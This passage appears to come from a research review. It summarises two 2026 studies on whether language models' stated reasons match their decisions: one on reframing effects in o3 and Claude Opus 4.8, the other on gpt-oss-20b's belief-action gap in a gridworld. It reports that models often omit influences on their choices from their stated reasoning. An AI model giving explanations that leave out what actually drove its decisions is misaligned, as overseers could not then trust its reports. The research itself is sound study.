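Another approach is to change the situation rather than the reasoning. If a model's stated reason for a decision is expected value, changing the expected values should change the decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), this happened in 59% of cases for o3 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. But reframing a report also reversed between half and four-fifths of selected decisions, and the models acknowledged the framing only 20% to 68% of the time. A stated reason can therefore predict a decision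 well and still omit much of what influenced it.

#### Better choices without a clearer picture of the state

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured state and choice separately. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Simple classifiers estimated from the network's internal values where the model took itself to be. The researchers also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated

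$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $q$ is the model's estimated belief about its current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the inferred value of that state. $R$ is zero when the model takes the best action by its own apparent beliefs and values.

The model's choices became more consistent after reasoning, with average $R$ falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But its internal record of the state became less precise, as the classifiers found the model's exact location in only 13.1% of cases after reasoning, down from 34.8% before.

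This seems to be evidence against the stored-state view, but the text may have recorded the location even if the internal values at the end of the reasoning did not. The values the researchers inferred were also unreliable. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves, while random guessing among four directions would predict 25%.

Okcu and colleagues then added a sentence to the reasoning stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that action in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time. The text can therefore strongly influence the choice, but both views can explain this effect because the added sentence stated a conclusion without a reason. A test to separate the two views would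 need to add a reason, such as a wall blocking the first route, and leave the model to draw the conclusion.
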